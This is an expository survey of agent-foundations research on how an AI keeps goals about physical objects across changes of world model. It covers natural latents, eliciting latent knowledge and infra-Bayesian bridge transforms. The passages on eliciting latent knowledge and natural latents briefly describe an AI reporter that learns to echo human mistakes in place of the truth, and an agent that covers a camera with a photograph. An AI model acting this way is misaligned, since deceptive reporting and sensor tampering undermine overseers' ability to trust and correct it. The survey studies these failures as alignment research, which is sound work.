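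Each hypothesis could come with instructions for converting its memory back into A's format, but those instructions would be $\nu$ again. A recogniser that looks for behaviour does better in this example. In B's memory a glider still returns to its shape every four steps, one row down and two columns to the right, so a recogniser that searches for small patterns that repeat and move would find it in both formats. This recogniser would fail if a hypothesis stored the grid in compressed form, where changing one cell can alter a long stretch of memory and nothing seems to move.

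### Oesterheld's formula for preferences

*Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) raises similar questions in ethics. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and Caspar Oesterheld wanted to state it precisely for a world that consists only of cells. Economists' versions begin with a list of agents and their utility functions. A grid of cells has no such list, so the formula must specify how to identify the agents and their preferences from the cells.

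Oesterheld calls any finite set of cells, together with their states, a structure. Let $str@i$ mean that a certain structure exists at step $i$, and let $u$ be a utility function that scores whole histories of the grid. The probability that the structure has the utility function $u$ is then

$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\, P(u)}{P(str@i)}$$

$P(u)$ is the plausibility of $u$ as a goal before anyone looks at the structure. $P(str@i \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise $u$ would choose this structure at step $i$. A structure therefore scores highly for goals that are plausible to begin with and that it serves much better than other structures would. It gets little credit for increasing entropy, for example, because almost any other structure would do the same. The formula equates a structure's goal with the goal of someone who might have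 chosen that structure. Oesterheld doesn't think the structure also has a hidden "true" goal that the probability estimates.

The total welfare of a history $h$ is a sum over every step, every structure and every utility function:

$$W(h) = \sum_{i} \sum_{str@i} \sum_{u} P(u \mid str@i)\, u(h)$$

The sum includes every structure, so nobody has to decide which ones are agents. Oesterheld relies on the assumption that, for meaningless clumps of cells, only constant utility functions get high probabilities. These functions give every history the same score, so they don't affect any choice.

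The formula deals with what kind of pattern counts by making it a matter of degree, but it deals less well with boundaries. If a structure is clearly an agent, adding a nearby cell that has nothing to do with its goal changes $P(str@i \mid u)$ and $P(str@i)$ by the same factor. The enlarged structure therefore has the same goals with the same probabilities, and the formula counts it too. With 50 irrelevant cells nearby there are $2^{50}$ such structures, so the sum includes the agent's preferences about $10^{15}$ times. An agent with fewer irrelevant cells around it would count for much less.

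The result also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a glider has only two candidate goals, to travel down and to the right or to keep exactly five cells alive, and suppose someone with the first goal would be twice as likely to choose a glider as someone with the second. If the first goal is 2 bits shorter to state, its prior odds are 4 to 1, the final odds are 8 to 1, and its probability is about 89 per cent. In a programming language where the first goal is 4 bits longer, its prior odds are 1 to 16, the final odds are 1 to 8, and its probability is about 11 per cent for the same glider. Oesterheld acknowledges that these distributions are ultimately subjective, and suggests Solomonoff's simplicity prior as a natural choice for $P(u)$. That prior depends on the length of a goal's description in terms of cells, so a change of format like the one between programs A and B can affect it too.

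Oesterheld lists other limits. No computer can evaluate the formula, and the infinite sum may have no finite value. Specifying $P(str@i \mid u)$ seems to require a settled theory of rational choice. Trivial agents with trivial preferences might also dominate the total, which is hard to check because nobody can calculate the total.

### Two servers, or one with thicker wires

Boundaries are hardest to draw when the things to count are running programs. Kosoy gave Filan a series of cases, starting with an AI that runs on two servers in different rooms. It seems to exist in two copies, and moving the servers into the same room shouldn't change that. In the next case, a single server computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. Then there is one ordinary computer with thicker wires, so that twice as many electrons do the same work. The count drops from two copies to one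 somewhere in this series, but it isn't obvious where.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers nearly the same series in reverse. He asks how many experiences there are when two brains, or two computers running the same mind, are in identical states. To find out where one mind becomes two, he starts with a computer made of thick copper wires and imagines a plane running lengthwise through each wire. Then a thin sheet of insulation replaces the plane, and finally the two halves move far apart. Drawing an imaginary plane changes nothing physical, and moving two halves that already work independently shouldn't create a mind, so the second mind must appear with the insulation. Before the insulation is added, current would flow across the plane to get round a blockage in one half, but afterwards the two halves would run differently if they received different inputs.

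Under this test, Kosoy's two servers are two copies wherever they stand, and the computer with thick wires is one. The server with redundant bytes is one copy if the duplicate results merge after each small operation, because neither chain of operations can continue without the other. If they merge only once an hour, each chain may run long enough by itself to support its own experience.

On this view, the number of copies need not be whole. Suppose each part of the insulation has some probability of letting a signal through at any moment. As this probability falls, the computer changes gradually from one system into two, and Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the second mind appears all at once. There might then be 1.78 experiences of the same kind. A single computer with unreliable parts that happens to run correctly might produce 0.85 of one. The experience would feel no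 different, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is suffering than when two are.

Kosoy rejects counting copies and told Filan that their number is "not even a well-defined thing". In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a universe either runs a given program on a given input or it doesn't, perhaps with some probability, and running it 80 times is no different from running it once. Runs on different inputs are still distinct, so if the universe runs the agent once with a red room as its input and once with a green room, both are facts about the universe. When *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mentions several copies of an agent, it associates them with different histories like these.

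Bostrom has two arguments against ignoring repeats. The first is that if a second identical brain added no experience, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere already, so nobody could add any pain to it. The second argument is about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvins, and others get 3.1 because something has gone wrong. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get it when it is true. Kosoy and Appel's theory deals with part of this problem with evidence. A hypothesis on which the agent sees everything usually has little influence on its choices, because everything happens whatever the agent does. That keeps such a hypothesis from misleading the agent, but it doesn't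 help the agent learn anything if the hypothesis is true.

Each view has odd consequences for an agent that tries to maximise a number. Suppose the agent wants as many copies as possible of some happy mind, and counts them in Bostrom's way. It could split a computer it already has in two with insulation, then split each half again, and after ten rounds it would have 1,024 copies from the same copper. Bostrom's idealised computer ignores the strength of the current, so real wires would set a limit, but the agent would still add insulation when its designers expected it to build computers. If fractional copies count, it could even gain a little by making the insulation slightly less leaky.

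An agent that counts in Kosoy's way has no reason to do this, or to build a second computer that runs the same program on the same input. For such an agent, a large number of paperclips has to be part of the computation itself. A simulation of a warehouse with 2,000 paperclips is a different computation from a simulation with 1,000, and the utility function can give it a higher score. But a universe might contain two factories at opposite ends of the galaxy, each with 1,000 paperclips and identical in every detail that the simulation includes. The designers have to say whether this universe runs one program that outputs 2,000, or a program that outputs 1,000 and counts only once even though it runs twice. Kosoy and Appel face the same question when they write a loss function for gliders. A recogniser that counts physical objects has trouble with wires and collisions, but here it would return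 2,000, as the owner of the two factories would expect.

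## Ways to keep goals about physical objects

A recogniser for physical objects would give the owner of the two identical factories the right count, so it is worth looking for one before giving up on goals about objects. Researchers have tried to compute one from the structure of two theories, and to learn one from people. Abram Demski has argued that an agent doesn't need one.

### Matching an old model to a new one

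De Blanc suggests handling a change in an agent's ontology by comparing the old and new models as machines and choosing the translation that makes them behave most alike. The method works on models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action $x$, the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$, and that state produces an observation with probabilities given by a matrix $A$. The agent keeps its motors and sensors, so only the hidden states differ between the two models.

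The translation $\varphi$ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution. A companion map $\psi$ runs from old states to new ones. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction and for the observations. De Blanc's program therefore looks for the $\varphi$ and $\psi$ that minimise

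$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi)\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all starting states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in the last two terms, so the matrix sizes don't fit. The terms here follow the explanation that goes with it.)

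De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation the program found matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, cell 2 with old cell 2, and cell 4 with old cell 3. It splits the middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The right end of the longer corridor gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand one step short of the right end, the same $\varphi$ would give cell 4 a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

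Even in this tiny world, the models don't match very well. An agent that steps right from the middle cell is certain to reach cell 4. The detour through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 36 per cent and the end of the corridor about 50 per cent.

The map $\varphi$ is still a value bridge rule, but nobody has to write it by hand, and its length doesn't affect the agent's beliefs. The method could also tell wires from ink drawings. If both models include a wire machine and a printer, the best $\varphi$ will match the wire machine's products in one model with its products in the other.

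However, this relies on the old model being right about what the machines do. Suppose a sealed warehouse has two levers. In the old model, the left lever fills it with paperclips and the right lever fills it with gravel. In the new, correct model, the levers are swapped. Nobody can see inside, so both models predict the same observations. Translating gravel in the new model as paperclips in the old one makes the two models agree perfectly. The agent therefore keeps pulling the left lever and fills the warehouse with gravel, even though its new model is correct.

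The method also doesn't scale. A ten-by-ten grid of on-off cells has $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$, and $\varphi$ needs an entry for every pair of an old and a new state. In the corridor, de Blanc's program improved random starting values step by step and got stuck at several different solutions. The translation above was the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths and new sensors.

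### Goals about events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski traces the demand for a map to a view called "reductive utility". On this view, a possible world is a complete arrangement of some basic stuff, such as quarks, and a utility function computes a number from it. If people care about beauty, the function has to detect beauty from the arrangement of quarks.

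Demski prefers a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. It assigns probabilities and utilities to events, which can be anything the agent is able to think about, such as "the tray is full". It doesn't require complete worlds to exist. Broome, who proved a theorem about social welfare within this theory, calls it "radically different" from Leonard Savage's better-known version of expected utility. Tables and quarks have equal standing in it, because the agent infers both from experience. The main constraint is that utilities have to average correctly. If $A$ and $B$ can't both happen, then

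$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose an agent gives "the tray is full" a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 10. It then hears about quantum fields and splits the event in two: the tray is full and atoms are basic (probability 0.2), or the tray is full and fields are basic (probability 0.1). If it gives both parts a utility of 10, the event's average utility is still 10 and the agent's goal has not changed. This seems to avoid the whole problem, because the agent never had to identify paperclips among the fields.

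But utilities of 15 and 0 also average to 10, because $(0.2 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 0)/0.3 = 10$. The averaging rule therefore permits an agent with these utilities as well as the one the designers want, even though this agent values full trays less as evidence for quantum fields comes in. Arbital's AIXI-atomic, which cared only about diamonds made of basic atoms, had much the same flaw.

Kosoy made a more general version of this objection in a review of the essay. Kosoy agrees with Demski that the problem of ontology is real, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change the utilities of those propositions. It would also need a proof that such an agent behaves well. Demski hopes to get this from logical induction, but Kosoy remains unconvinced.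 Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit.

The agent also still needs something that serves as a value bridge rule. When it designs a new alloy at the level of atoms, it has to know how likely a given arrangement of atoms is to be a paperclip. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory treats this likelihood as an ordinary conditional probability, so evidence can change it. But the evidence only helps if the agent already has some beliefs about how paperclips look and behave, so it also needs a source for those beliefs.

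Another of Demski's arguments for events concerns goals that no program can compute. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it ever pushes a button and loses 10 if it never does. A program that reads the world's history day by day will never finish if the agent never pushes the button, so it can't compute that history's utility. An agent that works with events needs only the probability that it will ever push the button. If it starts with a 1/2 chance of never pushing the button, a 1/4 chance of pushing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on, its expected utility is 0. After three idle days, the chance that it will ever push the button has fallen to 1/9, and the expected utility is about −7.8.

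Kosoy's counterexample is a world that picks a random program and pushes the button when that program halts. This world is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button ever gets pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs goals like this. Demski later conceded that the essay makes a poor case against utility functions as such, and shows only that the reductive view may have a more useful alternative.

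### Theories that refine a fixed picture of objects

Kosoy has sketched a way to keep a utility function over everyday objects. The designers write down a model of the objects they care about, but leave its laws partly open. The model gives ranges of permitted probabilities instead of single probabilities, with no weights within a range (Knightian uncertainty). Each of the agent's hypotheses describes the world in finer detail than this model and includes a map from its own states to the objects. The agent considers only hypotheses whose objects, under that map, behave within the permitted ranges.

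This makes the value bridge rule testable. Suppose the designers' model includes a law that a paperclip on a stack of paper holds the sheets together with a probability between 0.9 and 1 when someone shakes the stack. A map that counts ink drawings as paperclips would imply a probability close to 0, so the agent excludes it, however short it is. In the earlier case of the wires and drawings, nothing could have counted against the wrong map.

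The test can only rule out maps that break the designers' laws. A loop of string may hold paper as well as a wire does, so a map that counts loops of string could pass. Kosoy lists as an open question what an agent can learn when several hypotheses predict the same observations but disagree about the objects. The designers' model also never changes, so if the world doesn't behave as the model allows, the agent, like AIXI-atomic, has no true hypothesis. Loosening the laws makes this less likely but lets more wrong maps pass.

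Demski objected that people don't stick to one way of thinking about objects. Someone may think about a forest like a classical economist one day and like a hippie the next, and Demski thinks combining the values from both views takes philosophical work. Kosoy answered that this is a question about people, whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. On Kosoy's view, an AI would have to learn how those preferences change, because no mathematical theory of rational agents will predict it.

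### Concepts that any good model must contain

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people value things they can't observe directly, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables, which are used in a model to explain the data but aren't part of the data. People want strangers to actually be happy, even if they themselves never find out. To help people, an AI has to work out what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to the latent variables in theirs. Sometimes there may be nothing that does, for instance if somebody values the happiness of ghosts.

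Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows somebody pictures from different possible worlds. In some worlds, a genocide is happening in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks worlds low only when mass graves have made the news, so the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news.

Trees are a more hopeful example. An alien with a very different view of the world could still notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. They make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that the parts are independent given the latent.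 Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever model Bob uses. She has one exactly when her latent $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The second condition means that either part alone is enough to reveal $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent.

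For example, suppose a machine makes a batch of paperclips from a single coil of steel or brass wire. Let $X_1$ be the first half of the batch and $X_2$ the second half. Inspecting either half reveals the metal. Given the metal, scratches on one half give no information about scratches on the other. The metal is therefore a natural latent. Bob's theory may include only electrons, not metals, but if it explains why the two halves match, its variables must determine whether the wire was steel or brass.

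The proof starts from Bob's model, in which the two halves can share information only through his latent. Both halves reveal the metal, so his latent must carry that information too. Conversely, Bob can use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, because the two halves are always independent given either one. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each half alone must reveal it.

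One can also construct the map by taking a value of Bob's latent, using Bob's model to generate a possible first half of the batch from it, and applying Alice's test for steel to that half. The test gives the same answer for every first half that the model can generate from that value. This procedure is a value bridge rule, but it is the same for every theory that meets the conditions, so the agent doesn't need a new one each time its theory of physics changes.

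In practice the conditions hold only approximately. If the first fails by $\epsilon_1$ bits and the second by $\epsilon_2$, Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The bias explains everything the two batches have in common, so $\epsilon_1$ is 0 and the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

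They also expect the temperature of a gas to be close to a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. This would help de Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature and then adopted quantum theory. If the new theory explains why distant chunks give similar estimates, temperature must be a function of the theory's variables.

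Paperclips are harder because natural latents don't always exist, and an approximate one can be too loose to help. Suppose two inspectors each decide whether an object is a good paperclip, with both answers equally likely overall, and agree 90 per cent of the time. If the object's true quality explains the agreement, each inspector must be wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time. A single verdict then leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the quality, so another theory's latent could leave as much as 0.60 bits, out of a total of only one bit. More inspectors on each side would tighten this bound only if their mistakes were independent.

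The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025), which studies how to organise descriptions of the world into parts, aims at a similar guarantee. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) builds on its "objectivity theorem", which implies that two people who organise the same data efficiently enough will arrive at nearly equivalent variables. But *Condensation and relevance* (2026) points out that both theories begin with a few "given variables" that the agents agree on, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

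For an agent like AIXI, the only variables all hypotheses share are its own actions and observations. If $X_1$ is what one camera shows, and $X_1$ alone reveals the latent, then a goal about the latent is nearly the same as a goal about that camera's frames. An agent that tapes a photograph over the lens would destroy the agreement between that camera and the others. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns the distribution both agents expect, not what happens when one of them interferes with it.

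It is also unclear whether "paperclip" is the right kind of concept. The metal of a batch is one property with two possible values, while a goal about paperclips requires picking out objects and counting them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the work on natural latents has too few worked examples and ties the mathematics to them too loosely. A reader of that post doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, since rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Paperclips may be similar, because people's use of them to hold paper is what unites the steel, brass and plastic ones. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on this line of research, proposes to check the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, which should show how widely it applies.

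### Learning the map from human answers

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show if it follows a given plan. The AI's predictor may represent whether the diamond is really there, even when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. ARC wants to train a reporter to read the predictor's internal state and answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" People provide the right answers for cases they can judge, and the reporter has to generalize to cases they can't. The reporter is a value bridge rule learned from examples, and it could be trained to answer other questions, such as how many paperclips there are.

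An honest reporter would translate what the predictor represents. Another reporter could work out what a person would conclude from the camera footage and give that answer. The two agree wherever people are right, so training examples of that kind can't distinguish them. If people sometimes make predictable mistakes, the reporter that copies people fits the training examples better.

Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 training answers are wrong in a predictable way. The honest reporter has to treat the wrong answers as random errors, which takes about 0.081 bits per answer, or roughly 808 bits in total. The reporter that copies people predicts every answer, mistakes included, so a simplicity prior will favour it unless its program is more than 808 bits longer than the honest reporter's. Collecting more answers of the same kind increases this advantage, to about 8,080 bits for 100,000 answers. Better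 answers would help, but the designers wanted a reporter for the cases where people can't give them.

The designers could settle for a reporter that often fails to answer, as long as it never reports a missing diamond as safe. Some alignment researchers have argued that even this would be surprisingly powerful. If training always produced such a reporter, and each new reporter answered at least one new case correctly, the designers could add the new cases to the examples and train again. If this process never stalled, it would eventually produce a reporter that answers every case correctly, including cases that depend on what people want.

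One example is a surgical robot that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy but soon starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. If someone did the same to a diamond, the owner would have no reason to complain. A reporter that still applies "the diamond is in the vault" to the mirror-image diamond, but doesn't apply "the dog is healthy" to the mirror-image dog, must have information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. Answers to simple factual questions may not provide that information.

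A good reply is that the reporter can answer "unclear" in such cases, and the agent can choose plans for which the answer is clearly yes. This works quite well for a paperclip factory, which can keep making ordinary steel paperclips without having to decide whether a strange new object counts. It works less well for an agent that tries to maximise paperclips, because such an agent gains most from new designs, which the examples don't cover. The reporter also still has to recognise unclear cases.

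### Universal agents with other utility functions

Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a function $U(q, y)$ of the world's program $q$ and the agent's actions $y$. With a fixed sequence of actions, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q, y)$$

over the programs that fit what it has seen. The observations determine which programs remain, but they don't earn the agent any points.

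Suppose two programs remain, and the first is 2 bits shorter, so their probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. They predict the same camera frames whatever the agent does. Under the first program, pulling a lever makes 5 paperclips and pushing a button makes none. Under the second, the lever makes none and the button makes 30. The expected number of paperclips is $4/5 \times 5 = 4$ for the lever and $1/5 \times 30 = 6$ for the button, so the agent pushes the button. If the frames carry the same rewards for both actions, AIXI would be indifferent, because the actions are equally good under either program.

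Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading, since computing $U$ only requires working out what happens in each program and how desirable it is. That is true if $U$ is the right function, but writing $U$ means writing the universal recogniser that Soares left undefined.

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers only utility functions over the agent's history of actions and observations. If the agent has a finite lifetime, one can turn Mennen's $U$ into such a function by averaging it over all the programs that fit a history, much as Hibbard did with a learned model. The value bridge rule is then part of what is averaged.

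Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if histories that agree for long enough have close utilities. For example, a score that gives each day's paperclips half the weight of the previous day's is continuous if the factory's daily output is limited. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once and earns $1 - 1/t$ points for pressing it on day $t$. Pressing a day later always earns more, so no policy is best.

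The paper also considers AIXI hypotheses that predict a finite number of observations and then nothing more. One can interpret this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst continuation.

These two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, which can be pictured as a factory, the agent earns 1 point a day if it runs its machine slowly and 2 points a day if it runs it fast. Each day it runs the machine fast, there is a 50% chance that the record ends before that day's points arrive. The first day's points are multiplied by 1/2, the second day's by 1/4, and so on, so running slowly is worth 1 in total. If the end of the record means death, running fast is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, running fast is worth 4/3 even if the worst follows,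 because this environment never gives less than 1 point a day.

The owner of a real factory would want to know whether the machine keeps making paperclips after the camera fails. The owner couldn't learn this from either reading, because both assign a value to the missing part of the history without using any theory of what the machine is doing. An agent with Mennen's $U$ could use such a theory if the agent's hypotheses continued beyond the last observation.

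Assuming the worst has one technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, with guesses that only rise towards the true value, another program can approximate the best achievable value in the same way. The death reading can lose this property when rewards may be negative. This doesn't help anyone choose the utility function. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of the work, Wyeth doubts that a utility function that is both safe and useful is easy to write down, and adds that the paper doesn't tackle that problem directly.

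## How to tell which computations a universe runs

None of these methods can yet find the paperclips in an arbitrary theory of physics. Kosoy and Appel's agents don't have to find them, because their goals are about programs, and a program is the same mathematical object whatever the universe is made of. But these agents need a way to determine, from a theory of physics, which programs a universe of that kind runs. This test can't rely on finding processors or wires, since the theory may not contain any.

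As Kosoy explained it to Filan, a universe runs a program if its physical state would be different had the program's output been different. Suppose the paperclip factory has an inspection program that outputs 1 for a good paperclip and 0 for a bad one, and a gate opens whenever the output is 1. Had the program output 0 for a good paperclip, the gate would have stayed shut and the paperclip would have landed in another bin, so the universe runs the program on that paperclip. If nobody feeds the program a description of some imaginary paperclip, nothing in the factory depends on what the program would have output for it, and there is no sign that the universe runs the program on that input.

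The word "had" needs explaining, because a program's output is a mathematical fact. The product of 7 and 9, for example, could not have been 62. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat program outputs as something an agent can be uncertain about, as it can be about the weather.

### The two halves of a hypothesis

Let $R$ be a finite set of programs and $\Sigma$ the set of outputs they can give. A computational universe assigns one output to each program in $R$, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has eight members. Only one of the eight gives every program its actual output, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which.

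Some programs never finish and so have no output, but Kosoy told Filan that this turned out not to matter. Each computational universe assigns these programs an output anyway, and the agent stays uncertain about that output forever because no observation can confirm or refute it.

The other half is $\Phi$, the hypothesis's own set of physical states or histories. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$, covering what programs output, what the physical world is like, and how the two are connected. If someone runs a long calculation on a computer, the agent may not know the result or the number that will appear on the screen, but it can be sure that they will match. Kosoy calls this connection entanglement, which is unrelated to quantum entanglement. A hypothesis without entanglement would never imply that the universe runs any program, because its physical half would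 be the same whatever the programs output.

The agent's prior includes hypotheses that connect physical processes to programs in all sorts of ways, and the evidence favours some over others, so nobody has to tell the agent which connections hold. Kosoy and Appel want this to be a simplicity prior but didn't write one out in 2021. Kosoy suggested to Filan that one could adapt Solomonoff's construction by letting each program consult an oracle, an outside source of answers about which the agent assumes nothing.

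The oracle supplies Knightian uncertainty. $\Theta$ is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected loss over the set. An example from the same interview gives a general reason for using such a set. An agent sees one bit a day. One of its hypotheses is right about the even days, but all of them treat the odd days as fair coin tosses when two thirds of those bits are 0. An ordinary Bayesian agent can then fail to reach the right beliefs about the even days as well. An agent always risks this kind of error because it can't hold a complete model of the universe that contains it.

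For technical reasons, the probabilities within each member of the set may add up to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel call these members contributions. A contribution is like a probability distribution with some of the probability removed.

### Seven times nine

Suppose one of the programs in $R$ multiplies 7 by 9. Each computational universe in $\Gamma$ assigns that program an output, such as 63, 16 or 42. The computational universes compatible with a given complete physical history form a subset of $\Gamma$, written $\alpha$, and nothing in the physical state distinguishes its members.

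If every member of $\alpha$ gives 63, the history determines the answer, and the universe has run "7 times 9". If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing that happens in the universe can depend on the answer. Nobody has typed the problem into a working calculator, solved it in their head, or even laid 63 tiles in a 7 by 9 grid, because the number of tiles would also reveal the answer.

The tiled floor doesn't execute any instructions, so it doesn't run a program in the everyday sense. It counts under this definition because its state depends on the product, however that dependence comes about. For the same reason, the definition can't always distinguish two programs that compute the same thing in different ways. If an agent is certain that a slow program and a fast one always agree, then every member of $\alpha$ assigns both the same output, and any history that settles one also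 settles the other.

A history may also settle only part of an answer. Suppose the only trace of the product is a lamp that lights up if it is odd. Then $\alpha$ contains universes in which the answer is 61, 63 or 65 but none in which it is 62. Or suppose two programs each output 0 or 1, and the lamp lights up if their outputs match. When the lamp is on,

$$\alpha = \{(0,0),\ (1,1)\}$$

This state determines that the two programs have the same output, but not what that output is. A list of running programs would leave out this equality, which is why Kosoy and Appel work with sets like $\alpha$.

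### The bridge transform

The examples so far started from a history that was either compatible or incompatible with each computational universe. A real hypothesis gives probabilities, so $\alpha$ is uncertain too. The bridge transform turns a belief about pairs $(y, x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ a physical state, into a belief about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$. Its output, $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, is again a set of contributions. A contribution $\theta$ belongs to it exactly when two conditions hold:

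$$\text{(1)} \quad \theta(y,\alpha,x) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ y \in \alpha$$

$$\text{(2)} \quad \mathrm{pr}\; \chi\; (s \times \mathrm{id})_{*}\, \theta \,\in\, \Theta \quad \text{for every function } s: \Gamma \to \Gamma$$

Condition 1 requires the true outputs to be among those the physical state allows. For example, a triple can't combine "7 times 9 is 63" with an $\alpha$ in which every member gives 42.

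Read from right to left, Condition 2 starts with $(s \times \mathrm{id})_{*}\,\theta$, which applies $s$ to the first entry of every triple and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. Here $s$ can be any function that replaces computational universes with others. Then $\chi$ deletes the probability of any triple whose new first entry is no longer in its $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$, leaving a contribution over pairs. The result must be one that the original hypothesis $\Theta$ already allowed. If the physical state really doesn't distinguish the members of $\alpha$, swapping one for another should not contradict the hypothesis.

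Suppose there are three computational universes, in which 7 times 9 is 61, 63 and 65 respectively, and two possible physical states. One state is a lifeless planet, which the hypothesis allows with any of the three answers. The other contains a reliable calculator that shows 63 after someone types in 7 times 9, which the hypothesis allows only with the answer 63. In the calculator state, $\alpha$ can only be $\{63\}$. It cannot be $\{61, 63\}$, for example, because a function $s$ that replaces 63 with 61 would produce "the answer is 61 and the calculator shows 63", which the hypothesis rules out. On the lifeless planet, every replacement gives a permitted pair, so $\alpha$ can contain all three answers.

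Kosoy and Appel prove several results that suggest this definition is sensible. Dropping $\alpha$ from the output gives back the original $\Theta$, so the transform adds information about programs without changing any existing belief. Applying the transform again, with the sets $\alpha$ in place of the physical states, adds nothing new. An agent can also leave out any program whose output it can work out from the others, and restore it afterwards with the same result.

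### A lamp and a program

The simplest case with probabilities has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is off or on. The lamp depends on the program, but not reliably:

| Program's output | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The agent knows these numbers and has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. If the program isn't realised, $\alpha$ contains both outputs. Let $u$ be the probability of this happening with the lamp off. By condition 2, one can change the output to 0 throughout, so $u$ can't exceed 0.7. One can also change it to 1 throughout, so $u$ can't exceed 0.2. With the lamp on, the limits are 0.3 and 0.8. The total probability that the program is not realised is therefore at most

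$$\min(0.7,\,0.2) + \min(0.3,\,0.8) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$$

In general, this maximum is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two rows, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$d_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.7-0.2| + |0.3-0.8|\big) = 0.5$$

We can picture the lamp as controlled by one of two mechanisms, chosen by a fair coin flip. Under the first, the lamp is off 40 per cent of the time, whatever the program outputs. Under the second, the lamp is off when the program outputs 0 and on when it outputs 1. The lamp is therefore off with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.7$ when the output is 0, and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ when the output is 1, as in the table. The program affects the lamp only half the time, when the second mechanism controls it.

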